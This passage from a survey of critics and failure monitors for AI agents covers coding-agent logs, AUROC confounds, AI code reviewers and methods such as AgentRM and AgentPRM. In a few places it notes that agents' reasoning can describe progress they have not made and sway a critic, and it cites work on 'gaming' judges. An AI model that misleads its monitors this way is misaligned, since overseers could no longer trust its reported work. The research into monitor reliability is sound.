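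A correct verdict doesn't guarantee correct reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) examined critics that compare two answers and explain their choice. A reasoning critic with 7 billion parameters gave the right verdict with a flawed explanation 44% of the time, compared with 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from 2025. This was rare when models solved mathematical problems, which have so many possible answers that bad reasoning seldom leads to the right one. With only two answers to choose from, a critic can be right by luck half the time. Training that rewards only the verdict, as in the reinforcement learning for tool critics, therefore does little to ensure that the explanation is sound. Flawed explanations matter more when an agent has to act on the critic's comments than when the critic only selects attempts.

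## Studies of recorded agent runs, from benchmarks and from real use

Unlike the problems in the previous section's offline tests, real tasks seldom have known answers, so a critic for them has to learn from whatever the logs contain. Programming provides the best data, because a project's history shows what happened to an agent's code after the agent finished. In 2026 several groups used such logs, along with recorded benchmark runs, to train critics or to check what existing critics can predict.

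### From benchmark runs to real coding sessions

*A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies logs from OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents. It divides 38,241 conversations into 151,837 segments, each of which starts with a user's request and ends when the agent declares the work finished. A conversation often contains several segments because users reply with corrections and further requests.

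The logs don't record whether a segment succeeded, so the group used two stand-ins. The first is whether the project accepted ("merged") the pull request, which is the proposed set of changes that the segment contributed to. This label is crude, because every segment behind a pull request gets the same one, even if a later segment replaced its code. The second stand-in is code survival,

$$\text{survival}(s)=\frac{\text{lines from segment } s \text{ that remain in the final merged change}}{\text{all lines that segment } s \text{ added or modified}}.$$

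Only 6% of segments have a merge label and 4% a survival label.

To learn from the other segments, the group defined 24 features of behaviour that a reader can recognise from the log alone. Thirteen describe faults of the agent, such as skipping tests or misunderstanding the request. Nine describe the user's reaction, such as frustration or a request to undo the work, and two describe technical breakdowns. OpenAI's o3 labelled the segments without seeing what happened to the code. The group then trained a critic from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to predict both the features and the outcome. The critic takes about one second per segment, compared with 17 for o3.

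The central test was how well critics trained on benchmarks work in real use. One critic was trained only on 4,238 runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks checked by unit tests. On held-out segments from real use, its AUROC was 0.48 for predicting merged pull requests and 0.45 for predicting code survival. The standard errors are just under 0.02, so the first figure is no better than guessing and the second is slightly worse. Adding about 4,300 real segments with survival labels to the training data raised the AUROC for code survival from 0.45 to 0.65.

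The benchmark-trained critic was weak even on benchmarks, so the move to real use removed only a small ability. Its AUROC was 0.59 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 issues (bug reports and requests) from open-source Python projects. Training on the features as well as the outcomes had mixed effects. It raised the AUROC for survival to 0.69 when only fully surviving code counted as a success, but two other ways of using the survival score gave 0.54 and 0.51. For merged pull requests, adding the features lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.58.

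The features help explain why the benchmark-trained critic failed. Wang and colleagues compared success rates with and without each behaviour, and the table shows the differences in percentage points.

| Behaviour | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfinished or non-working code | −21 | −21 | +1 |
| Too little testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Misunderstood request | −25 | −16 | −5 |
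| Same failed action three or more times | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| User asks to undo the work | n/a | n/a | −13 |

On the benchmarks, unfinished code usually fails the tests and the run ends there. In real use, the user can ask the agent to finish the work, and the lines from the first attempt may well survive. Surviving code can also be wrong, since survival only means that nobody removed it before the merge. A critic might therefore judge correctness well but predict survival badly. Because the conditions and the definition of success changed together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

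### Choosing among runs by two models

Wang and colleagues also used their critics to choose among eight recorded runs per SWE-bench issue, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. On the 148 issues where some runs succeeded and others failed, a random choice succeeded 57.9% of the time and the best critic's choice succeeded 73.8%, a gain of 15.9 points. The choice makes no difference on the other 352 issues, so the gain over all 500 is about 4.7 points ($15.9\times148/500$).

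The gain was much smaller when the critic chose among runs by a single model. The table shows the change, in percentage points, compared with choosing a run at random.

| Critic's training | Sonnet 4.5, best of 4 | Opus 4.5, best of 4 | Both, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark runs only | +3.9 | −8.8 | −12.3 |
| Survival labels, no features | +7.0 | −8.1 | +5.7 |
| Features, success = all code survives | +3.9 | +2.6 | +15.9 |
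| Features, success = at least half survives | +1.8 | −1.2 | +14.2 |
| Features, exact survival fraction | +1.8 | +0.4 | −12.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the features help a critic carry over from one underlying model to another. The third row supports this, because its critic was the only one with a clear gain on Opus. But gains of 3 or 4 points on at most 148 issues could be due to chance.

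The last row suggests another explanation for the 15.9 points. The critic in that row did slightly better than chance on each model's runs separately, but 12.3 points worse than chance when it chose from both models' runs together. This is hard to explain unless it tended to pick the weaker model's runs. By the same reasoning, much of the best critic's gain probably came from picking the stronger model's runs. A developer who uses only one model wouldn't get that part of the gain.

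The group also tested early stopping, which accepts the first attempt that scores above 0.5. With the best critic, this rule beat a random choice by 17.7 points and needed an average of 1.35 attempts instead of eight, or 83% fewer. The gain in success is hard to interpret, because the rule also gained 12.9 points with the benchmark-trained critic, which did worse than chance at picking the best of eight attempts.

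In a final experiment, the group fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B on real segments that the critic rated highly. The resulting agent solved 239 of the 500 issues, compared with 231 after training on random segments and 252 after training on segments whose code had fully survived. The critic's eight-issue advantage over random selection could be due to chance.

### What a failure predictor's accuracy measures

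The benchmark-trained critic had an AUROC above 0.5 on SWE-bench but chose worse than chance among runs of the same issue. This can happen because AUROC usually compares runs of different tasks, so a predictor can score well by recognising hard tasks even if it can't tell a good run from a bad run of the same task.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) illustrates the problem with a toy example. Half the issues are easy, and the agent solves each of them in 90% of runs. The other half are hard, and it solves each of them in 10% of runs. The outcome is otherwise random, so nothing else in a run predicts whether it will succeed. The example also includes a score that is high for hard issues and low for easy ones.

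The score's AUROC is the probability that it correctly ranks a random failed run against a random successful one, with ties counted as half. The failed run comes from a hard issue 90% of the time, and the successful run comes from an easy issue 90% of the time, so the score ranks the pair correctly in $0.9\times0.9=81\%$ of cases. In another 18%, both runs come from the same kind of issue and their scores tie, which adds 0.09. The AUROC is therefore $0.81+0.09=0.90$. Two runs of the same issue always get the same score, so the AUROC within a single issue is 0.50.

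The same can happen with real tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two issues from Django, a web framework. The same agent solved one in nine of ten runs and the other in one of ten. A predictor given only these two rates also reaches 0.90 over the 20 runs.

They split the usual figure, the pooled AUROC, into two parts:

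$$A_{\text{pool}}=w\,A_{\text{within}}+(1-w)\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{within}}$ covers pairs of runs by the same model on the same task, $A_{\text{cross}}$ covers all other pairs, and $w$ is the share of pairs that are of the first kind. In the Django example, $w$ is 18% because there are only two tasks, but with thousands of tasks it is close to zero. In the group's main collections of runs, $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled figure almost entirely reflects comparisons between different tasks or models.

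Shi and Assunção measured how much this matters on SWE-bench Verified. They used 3,492 runs by seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, with one run per model and issue. Their predictors took the first part of a run as input, without the issue's text or the model's name. For comparison, they built two scores that don't use the run. The difficulty score is the share of 16 other models that failed the issue, and the model score is the model's overall failure rate. The table gives AUROCs for runs still in progress after 20 steps.

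| Score | All pairs | Same issue | Same issue, weaker model failed | Same issue, stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue difficulty | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Model's failure rate | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Predictor reading the run | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The difficulty score did far better than the predictor over all pairs, and the model's failure rate did better within an issue. The predictor seems to have recognised the style of weaker models and marked their runs as risky. As the last two columns show, it was usually wrong when the stronger model failed and the weaker one succeeded. If it had detected signs of failure in the run, it should have been right more than half the time whichever model failed.

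Adding the predictor's output to the two simple scores changed the pooled AUROC by −0.001, and all 18 versions of the predictor gave a change equivalent to zero. A separate test within issues also found no measurable benefit. But the predictors were simple. Most were regressions on word frequencies, and the rest used a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. A strong reasoning critic might still find signs of failure that these predictors missed.

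### Which failures a retry can fix

The remedy for a failure depends on its cause. A retry can fix a bad run, but it seldom helps if the issue is beyond the model. In the toy example, 90% of failures occur on hard issues, where a retry works only 10% of the time. The difficulty score flags exactly these failures and misses the ones on easy issues, where a retry would work 90% of the time.

Switching to another model can look more useful than it is. In a second toy example, model A solves every issue with probability 0.7 and model B with probability 0.6. Running both solves the issue in $1-0.3\times0.4=88\%$ of cases, but running A twice solves it in $1-0.3^2=91\%$. The gain over a single run of A therefore comes from the second attempt, not from the models having different strengths.

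The real data looked similar. The best of the seven models solved 76.8% of issues, and 86.8% of issues were solved by at least one model. Choosing a model for each issue in advance gained only 0.41 percentage points over always using the best one. Passing every failure to one fixed second model gained 6.91 points, assuming that failures are detected perfectly.

With only one run per model and issue, a bad run can't be distinguished from a hard issue. Shi and Assunção therefore added a pilot in which two Llama models (8 and 70 billion parameters) each attempted 522 issues at least four times. Issue difficulty accounted for 53% of the variation in outcomes, differences between runs of the same model on the same issue for 42%, and particular models' strengths on particular issues for 4.6%. Bad runs are therefore common, and retries could fix many of them if a critic could identify them. These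 proportions may not hold for current models, because both Llama models are much older and weaker than the seven in the main comparison.

### How early a failing run becomes recognisable

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues had much more data with repeated runs, including about 80,000 runs by three Llama 3 models and 67,000 by Qwen3-Coder-480B. They could compare the same model's failures and successes on the same task, which kept both task difficulty and model ability constant.

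For the Llama models, the AUROC within tasks was 0.52 after two turns, 0.60 after ten and 0.65 after twenty. For the stronger Qwen model, it stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 over the same range, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Across 17 models on another benchmark, failures were harder to predict for more capable models, with an AUROC within tasks of 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. The models differ in other ways too, so capability may not be the cause, but the pattern fits Song and colleagues' earlier finding that better models make errors that are harder to spot.

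Existing monitors had the same weakness. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt one called Automata and closely matched its published AUROC on complete runs (0.81, compared with 0.80). After one turn, the rebuilt monitor's AUROC within tasks was 0.51. Another monitor, EarlyEval, reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72 before the agent had done anything, when its scores could depend only on the task. At the end of the run, its AUROC within tasks was still below 0.58.

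Some evaluations also give the monitor information it wouldn't have in use. For example, testing after 25% of a run requires knowing how long the run will be, and length is related to failure. Automata scored 0.63 at that point, but 0.57 when tested after a fixed number of turns that covered about as much of the run.

*Last Step Matters* (2026) tested five measures of an agent's uncertainty on 15 combinations of model and benchmark. None averaged above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were still below 0.70 when the run was 90% complete. The agent's stated confidence then rose to 0.85 at completion. A critic may therefore be much more useful for reviewing finished work than for interrupting a run, although part of the 0.85 may again reflect the difficulty of the tasks.

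Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to find out how accurate a monitor must be before stopping runs early is worthwhile. In one collection, stopping early helped only when the monitor's within-task AUROC reached 0.84 with a large budget and 0.93 with a smaller one, but early monitors reached only 0.50 to 0.55. Knowing which tasks were easier helped far more. With 2 million tokens, a policy that favoured tasks another model had found easy solved 162 tasks, compared with 53 when the agent took the tasks in turn. Replays can't show what an agent would do after a warning.

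Published AUROCs for failure predictors often lie between 0.85 and 0.94. A score in that range doesn't show that a predictor can recognise a failing run, because in one test, predicting failure only from how often the model failed its other attempts at the same task gave an AUROC of 0.89. The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.94 but still made some agents less successful.

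A pooled AUROC is still informative for some decisions, such as whether a booking agent should hand a difficult-looking request to a person before starting on it. New tasks have no record of earlier attempts, so the first few steps of a run may be the best available evidence of difficulty. On the Llama runs, a predictor that used five turns had a pooled AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.60 for one that used only the issue's text and the project.

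Neither study changed the agent's tools or surroundings, but the results suggest how such a change could mislead a predictor. Suppose the predictor has learned that trips with several stops often fail, but after the airline's update, simple searches on certain dates fail instead. It would keep flagging the complicated trips and miss the new failures, unless it had also learned to recognise signs of failure in the run itself.

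### Code reviewers in daily use

Automated code reviewers, which read a proposed change and comment on possible bugs, are the critics with the most published data from real use. OpenAI trained one as part of its Codex coding models. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers at OpenAI change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *RovoDev Code Reviewer* (2026) reports that 38.7% of comments from Atlassian's reviewer led to code changes over a one-year evaluation.

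Such rates depend heavily on what counts as acting on a comment. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) examined 54,713 comments in 341 Python projects and counted a comment as resolved if someone had marked its discussion thread as resolved on GitHub. The company behind Cursor used a language model to judge whether developers had addressed each comment before merging (Zhao, *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*).

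| Reviewer | Thread marked resolved | Judged to be addressed before merging |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 72.9% | 46.7% |
| Cursor | 67.2% | 78.1% |
| OpenAI Codex | 54.8% | 45.1% |

The two counts rank the reviewers differently, and Cursor ranks first in its own maker's count. The counts differ in the projects they cover as well as in the definition they use.

A stricter definition gives a much lower figure. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025 from 300 open-source projects. Developers adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of those from people.

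Ignored comments aren't necessarily wrong. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions of unresolved comments and found that only 67 of the comments were incorrect. In 114 discussions, developers had accepted the comment without marking it resolved. In another 112, they had deliberately written the code that way, often for reasons the reviewer couldn't see. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's engineers mark less than 1% of its own reviewer's findings as incorrect. The actual error rate could be higher, since an engineer may ignore a wrong finding without marking it.

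Acting on a comment doesn't always fix the problem either. Alenezi (2026), in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution*, gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities. A developer may fix it for −3, the reviewer's example, but leave it accepting zero. Alenezi built artificial code histories with 441 such problems and tested a rule that treats a comment as resolved once the commented line has changed. The rule counted the problem as resolved in 72.9% of the versions where it was still present. The histories were designed to include partial repairs and problems that returned after being fixed, so the rate in real projects could be much lower.

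Some reviewers also learn rules from people's past comments, but how often they cite a rule is a poor measure of its value. In *From Code Review Comments to Reuse in Production*, Asada, Nakasaka and colleagues (2026) followed 464 learned rules at a Japanese company for up to 65 days. The reviewer cited 259 of them at least once, but only 94 led to a recorded code change. The researchers also examined 79 comments that cited a rule and found that 45 didn't ask for any change.

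None of these rates shows how many bugs a reviewer misses. OpenAI accepts more misses in return for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. If developers act on most of a reviewer's comments, it may therefore be because the reviewer comments only on obvious problems.

Atlassian uses a small model to decide which comments from its code-review tool to show. It first trained the model on about 10,000 comments from a limited set of projects, with a record of whether the developer changed the line after each comment. When Atlassian extended the tool to all its projects, the share of comments that led to changes fell from about 40% to 33%. The share returned to about 40% after the company retrained the model on 53,000 comments from the wider set.

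Changing the policy did less damage. Atlassian replaced GPT-4o, the model that writes the comments, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the rate stayed about the same without retraining. The new model may have written better comments, hiding some loss of accuracy in the selection. At OpenAI, developers acted on 46% of the reviewer's comments on code written entirely by Codex and 53% of its comments on code written by people. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. In a separate test on known bugs, however, when they gave the reviewer less computing time, its detection rate fell faster on Codex's code, which the same underlying model had written, than on human code.

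## Experiments in which a critic chooses among attempts

Offline tests and recorded runs give several reasons to doubt that a critic trained under one set of conditions will work under another. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2025) provide the best contrary evidence in *AgentRM*. They trained a critic on three tasks and had it choose among an agent's attempts at nine tasks, including those three. The agent's average score rose from 52.7 to 61.5, and the agent improved on five of the six tasks that were new to the critic.

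### How AgentRM learns to score a run

The policy and the critic both start from LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta released in 2024. The three training tasks are shopping on a simulated website (WebShop), household chores in a text-based world (ALFWorld) and simple science experiments (SciWorld). Training has three steps:

1. A copy of the policy learns from about 3,100 expert demonstrations, so that it succeeds often enough for its attempts to be informative.
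2. This copy explores about 12,000 other training tasks by tree search. Each point in the tree is a state, meaning everything the agent has seen and done so far. In each of 40 rounds, the software picks a promising state, the policy proposes up to five different next actions, and it then plays one attempt to the end from each resulting state. The final reward is the first estimate of the new state's value. The software also averages it into the values of the states that led there.
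3. The critic learns to predict these values from the text of the states, by minimising the squared error. The group left out states with fewer than three visits because their values are too uncertain.

To pick a promising state in the second step, the software starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the next state $s$ with the highest

$$V(s)+c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log N_{\text{parent}}}{1+N(s)}},$$

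where $V$ is the current value estimate, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is 0.5. The first term favours states that have gone well so far, and the second favours states that the search has seldom tried.

For the main test, the group used the original 8-billion-parameter model, without the demonstrations. They used the critic for best-of-5 selection and for beam search, in which the critic guides the model during the run. The software keeps five unfinished attempts, samples five next actions for each, and retains the best five of the 25 results. Beam search requires an environment that the software can copy or rewind.

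### Results on tasks the critic had not seen

The scores below are the percentage of each task that the agent completed, except for Maze, where they are success rates. The average gives more weight to tasks with more test cases. The "untrained judge" is the same 8B model, prompted to pick the best of five attempts.

| Task | Test cases | One attempt | Untrained judge, best of 5 | AgentRM, best of 5 | AgentRM, beam search |
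|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop (trained) | 200 | 57.8 | 55.6 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| ALFWorld (trained) | 134 | 51.1 | 59.0 | 67.7 | 72.4 |
| SciWorld (trained) | 90 | 48.5 | 29.3 | 50.1 | 51.7 |
| BabyAI, a grid world | 112 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 70.6 | 71.2 |
| Jericho, text adventures | 20 | 22.5 | 20.3 | 30.0 | 29.1 |
| Pddl, planning puzzles | 60 | 37.7 | 22.9 | 33.3 | 41.4 |
| Maze | 25 | 52.0 | 72.0 | 80.0 | 72.0 |
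| ToolQuery, looking up information | 60 | 76.1 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 79.3 |
| ToolOperation, to-do lists and spreadsheets | 40 | 41.6 | 41.9 | 43.9 | 40.6 |
| Average | 741 | 52.7 | 52.1 | 61.5 | 63.3 |

Best-of-5 raised scores on the six unseen tasks by about 10 points on average, slightly more than on the three trained ones. But two thirds of that gain comes from BabyAI, which Xia and colleagues describe as similar to ALFWorld and SciWorld. Most of the rest comes from Maze, where the agent solved 20 mazes instead of 13. On the other four unseen tasks together, the critic added about 2 points. The fall on Pddl and the rise on Jericho are small enough, given the number of test cases, that they could be due to chance. Beam search did no better than best-of-5 on the unseen tasks as a group, so its higher average comes entirely from the trained ones.

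The untrained judge's results show that five attempts aren't enough without a good way to choose among them. Its average was 0.6 points below that of a single attempt, mostly because of SciWorld. The five attempts may simply have been worse, because they were random samples, while the single attempt always used the model's most probable words. On ToolQuery, the untrained judge did slightly better than the trained critic.

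Results from a small 2024 model are weak evidence of what untrained judges can do now. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) reports that selection on long tasks improves when a judge uses a finer scale, scores each attempt several times and rates each criterion separately. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) examined such scores, produced with GPT-5.6 Luna, for 36 command-line tasks on which some runs had succeeded and others had failed. The median gap between competing runs was 0.049, and on 14 tasks it was below 0.02. Best-of-N only requires ranking the runs correctly, but with gaps that small, a little noise in the scores can change which run is chosen.

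### Why a critic might transfer better than a policy

Xia and colleagues expected a critic to transfer better than a fine-tuned policy. Fine-tuning makes a policy more likely to produce the action sequences in its training data, which can make it less likely to produce unfamiliar ones that would have worked. A critic learns to estimate how close a state is to success, and that estimate should depend less on the exact wording of the actions.

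AgentRM first reports an experiment with three tasks, training on one at a time and testing on the other two. Fine-tuning the policy lowered its score on the other tasks in all six cases, by 8 to 44 points. Training a critic instead, and using it to choose the best of five attempts, changed the scores by −2 to +16 points, with an average of +4. Agents fine-tuned on many tasks show the same weakness. ATLAS had a higher average than AgentRM's 64.9, but it had trained on seven of the nine tasks. On the other two, Jericho and Pddl, it scored 18.2 and 15.8, both below the original model's scores.

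These results strongly support leaving the policy unchanged, but they are weaker evidence that critics generalise better than policies. A critic can only choose among attempts that the original policy makes, so even a useless critic leaves the agent with an ordinary attempt. Fine-tuning changes the attempts themselves, so a policy fine-tuned on science experiments may issue laboratory commands in a shopping task. The difference would therefore appear even if critics and policies generalised equally badly.

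A more direct test of the explanation used pairs of states from the unseen tasks, one clearly closer to the goal than the other. The critic picked the closer state 95% of the time in Maze and 77% in BabyAI, but only 58% to 73% of the time in the other four tasks, where guessing would give 50%. The untrained judge did better than the critic on ToolQuery (81% versus 73%) and Pddl (71% versus 65%). So the critic's ability to judge progress transferred to new places to navigate, but much less to new tools. It didn't transfer to mathematics either. Using AgentRM to choose among five solutions lowered accuracy from 81.1% to 79.1% on the school problems of GSM8K and raised it from 48.4% to 49.2% on MATH500.

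### New policies and new action names

The critic was trained only on attempts by LLaMA-3-8B, so using it with other policies tests a shift that affects only the critic. With LLaMA-3-70B, best-of-5 selection by the critic raised the average score from 62.4 to 74.9, a larger gain than for the 8B model. Scores rose by about 16 points on the tasks used in training and about 7 on unseen tasks. The critic also improved the scores of two smaller Llama models by 3 and 7 points and those of a fine-tuned version of the 8B model by 6.

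Qwen2.5-14B, the only policy from another model family, improved on average from 52.1 to 59.3, but its ToolQuery score fell from 80.0 to 48.3. With 60 test cases, that drop is too large to be due to chance. Unless Qwen's randomly sampled attempts were much worse than its single attempt, the critic must have systematically preferred bad ones.

Xia and colleagues also reworded the commands in ALFWorld without changing their meaning, for example from "clean the cup with the sink" to "clean the cup using the sink" and from "go to" to "move to". Replacing "with" by "using" cut the success rates of two agents fine-tuned on ALFWorld, AgentGym from 61.9% to 29.1% and Agent-FLAN from 67.2% to 21.6%. The agent with AgentRM stayed at 54.5%. Across four such changes, its success rate never fell below 48.5%.

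A fifth test removed ALFWorld from the training data. AgentRM's entry for this test is identical to its original result on both measures, so the group may have copied the earlier result instead of retraining the critic. The group also did not test the original policy under the new names without a critic. That policy had never memorised the old commands and could read the new ones in its instructions, which may explain most of the stability.

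### Scoring promise and progress

AgentRM's critic estimates how likely a run is to end well. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *AgentPRM*, call this quantity promise and add a second one, progress, which is how much the latest action changed it. (This is the web-shop system mentioned earlier, not Choudhury's method of the same name.) If $Q(s_t,a_t)$ is the promise of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the value of the state before the action, progress is

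$$A(s_t,a_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)=Q(s_t,a_t)-Q(s_{t-1},a_{t-1}).$$

The second equality holds if actions have predictable effects and the only reward comes at the end. Let $q_t$ be the critic's score after step $t$ and $\hat q_t$ its training target. Leaving out constant factors, the critic minimises

$$(q_t-\hat q_t)^2+\big[(q_t-q_{t-1})-(\hat q_t-\hat q_{t-1})\big]^2.$$

Suppose the targets for two steps are 0.5 and 0.6. One critic predicts 0.6 and 0.7, and another predicts 0.6 and 0.5. Both are wrong by 0.1 at each step, so the first term is the same for both. But the second critic predicts a fall where the targets rise, which makes a good action look bad, and only the progress term penalises that.

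The group compared three critics in beam search, with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy. "Narrow" search keeps two attempts and tries two actions for each, while "wide" search keeps eight and tries eight for each.

| Task | One attempt | Outcome model, narrow → wide | Promise only, narrow → wide | AgentPRM, narrow → wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 46.0 | 51.0 → 57.0 | 50.5 → 54.5 | 61.0 → 76.0 |
| BabyAI | 67.4 | 83.9 → 83.7 | 72.7 → 89.1 | 84.4 → 89.8 |
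| TextCraft, crafting items | 29.8 | 38.1 → 43.3 | 39.1 → 44.3 | 47.4 → 56.7 |

The advantage is large on WebShop and TextCraft, but AgentPRM and promise alone perform almost equally in wide search on BabyAI. Removing the progress term from AgentPRM also lowered its results.

The group's training targets combine the final reward with the critic's own predictions. It also reports that, on the two agent tasks compared, labels from repeated continuations needed about two to three times as much generated text as these targets and gave slightly worse results. However, the continuation method was a weak baseline because it used the crude "hard" labels described earlier.

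These experiments don't test distribution shift, because they use the same three tasks AgentPRM was trained on. AgentPRM's definition of progress may also work less well with live services. If a flight search times out, the chance of success falls even though the search was a good action, and the critic would score that action as negative progress.

### A critic for coding agents

In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter critic based on Qwen3 to read a coding agent's whole run, write an analysis and predict whether the code would pass its tests. GPT-5.5 first compared successful and failed runs on the same issue and explained what made the difference. The critic was trained on about 10,000 of these explanations, then by reinforcement learning on about 100,000 runs, with a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

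On 43,445 runs from issues absent from training, the critic's accuracy rose from 57% for the original model to 66% after supervised training and 78% after reinforcement learning. But 66% of the test runs were successful, so a critic that always answered "passed" would also score 66%. Only the reinforcement-trained critic beat that overall, and on issues from R2E-Gym, one of the three sources, it scored 62%, while always answering "passed" would score 68%.

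The trained critic passes 85% of good runs and 36% of bad ones. On this test set, 82% of the runs it passes are good. By the base-rate calculation given earlier, that share would drop to 21% if only one run in ten were good.

Only the issues changed between training and testing, and all runs came from one agent model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, working in OpenHands. Hu and Chong did not test best-of-N. Their accuracy figures mix runs of different issues, as a pooled AUROC does, so some of the improvement may come from recognising hard issues.

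### Should the critic read the reasoning?

AgentRM's critic normally receives the policy's reasoning, its actions and every observation except the last. The researchers retrained the critic with parts of this input removed and repeated the best-of-5 test.

| What the critic reads | Average, nine tasks |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, actions and observations | 61.5 |
| Actions and observations | 61.1 |
| Reasoning and actions | 61.2 |
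| Actions only | 58.3 |

Removing only the reasoning or only the observations made almost no difference. The policy's reasoning usually restates what it has just seen, so each can partly replace the other. Removing both lowered performance by about 6 points on the unseen tasks but only 1.5 on the trained ones. The critic may have learned which actions usually work in the familiar environments and needed more context elsewhere, though a large part of the drop comes from the 25 mazes.

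General models used as judges seem to benefit more from the reasoning. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) compared judges that read a web agent's reasoning with the same judges shown only its actions and screenshots. Without the reasoning, the judges recognised a smaller share of the successful runs, with a drop of up to 13 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini. An action such as a click on a numbered button can be hard to interpret without knowing what the agent was trying to do. But a judge that misses more successes isn't necessarily worse at ranking runs, because it may have become stricter about all of them.

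The reasoning can also mislead a critic when it describes progress that the agent has not made. Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *R2E-Gym* that a critic for coding agents could give too much weight to the agent's thoughts and too little to the final code. They trained the critic from Qwen2.5-Coder-14B to choose among up to 26 attempts by a 32B agent. The agent solved 34.4% of the SWE-bench Verified issues in one attempt. Selection by either the critic alone or tests written by another model levelled off at 42% to 43%, and combining the two reached 51%. The tests ran the code but often couldn't separate the candidates. The critic could, though it was sometimes swayed by how the run was worded. The training projects didn't overlap with those in the benchmark, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar code.

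The evidence therefore moderately supports showing a critic the agent's reasoning. The reasoning helps most when the critic has little other information, and using it is safer alongside evidence that doesn't come from the agent's own account. AgentRM and R2E-Gym both used policies that write short thoughts before each action, so neither result covers the long traces that the mathematics critic described earlier handled poorly.

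### More attempts, votes and larger models

The first few attempts bring most of the benefit. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024), a critic raised the share of solved issues from 20.6% with one attempt to 29.8% with eight, but another eight added only 2.2 points. Gains continued for longer with AgentPRM on WebShop, where success rose from 64.5% with 8 attempts to 74.0% with 64, or about 3 points per doubling.

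Whether the success rate keeps rising with more attempts depends on the critic's training. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained critics for coding agents on different amounts of data. Choosing among 32 attempts, the final critic raised the success rate of Qwen3-Coder-Flash from 51.6% to 62.0% and of the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Max from 67.0% to 74.6%. Results generally improved with more attempts when critics were trained on more than 20,000 runs, but got worse for some critics trained on fewer than 5,000. Shum and colleagues attribute the decline to critics overrating unfamiliar runs, which fits the theory of over-optimisation.

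The clearest case of harm comes from the AgentPRM experiments. When an outcome reward model guided beam search on WebShop with the small Qwen2.5-0.5B model, the success rate was 19.5% in narrow search and 8.0% in wide search. Outcome reward models learn from finished attempts, but beam search requires them to score unfinished ones, so the critic's inputs also differed from its training data.

AgentRM tested larger pools only on Pddl, with 8 to 128 attempts. As the pool grew, results kept improving with its critic but eventually got worse with a variant that derived its scores from the model's word probabilities. Best-of-5 had scored below a single attempt on Pddl, so some of the extra attempts only brought the score back up to that of a single attempt.

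Majority voting needs no critic, but it works poorly for agents because two good actions or programs rarely have identical text. *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) tested voting on each next action. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites, success fell from 22.6% without voting to 15.1% with 20 candidates, probably because similar actions split the vote. Another option is to use the policy's own confidence and choose the attempt to which it gave the highest average word probability. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025) describes this method as dependable and found no substantial improvement from using a larger model as a judge, though a noticeable gap to perfect selection remained.

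The AgentRM experiment has no comparison with voting or with any other method that uses the same amount of computing, but its results allow a rough one. Five attempts by an 8B model take about as much computing as one attempt by a 40B model, and running the critic adds to that, so the total is probably close to that of a single attempt by LLaMA-3-70B. The small model with the critic scored 61.5, and the large model alone scored 62.4. On the six unseen tasks, the large model was ahead by about 3 points, and it didn't need a simulator for extra attempts.

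## Experiments in which a critic intervenes or reviews

Best-of-N selection needs several attempts at a task, but a booking agent in live service usually gets only one. A critic can then either interrupt that run or review the result before anyone accepts it. Experiments from 2026 had mixed results. In one, an accurate critic that interrupted agents lowered one agent's success rate by about 30 percentage points. In another, a critic that reviewed finished work improved results by as much as 9.5 points on average across seven models.

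### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues published the negative result in February 2026, along with the formula for when intervention helps. Their critic is a fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B, small enough to run after every step with little delay. They trained it on 7,636 steps from agent runs on GAIA and on HotPotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia articles. They labeled each step with the final outcome of its run. The critic's AUROC was 0.94 on tasks left out of training.

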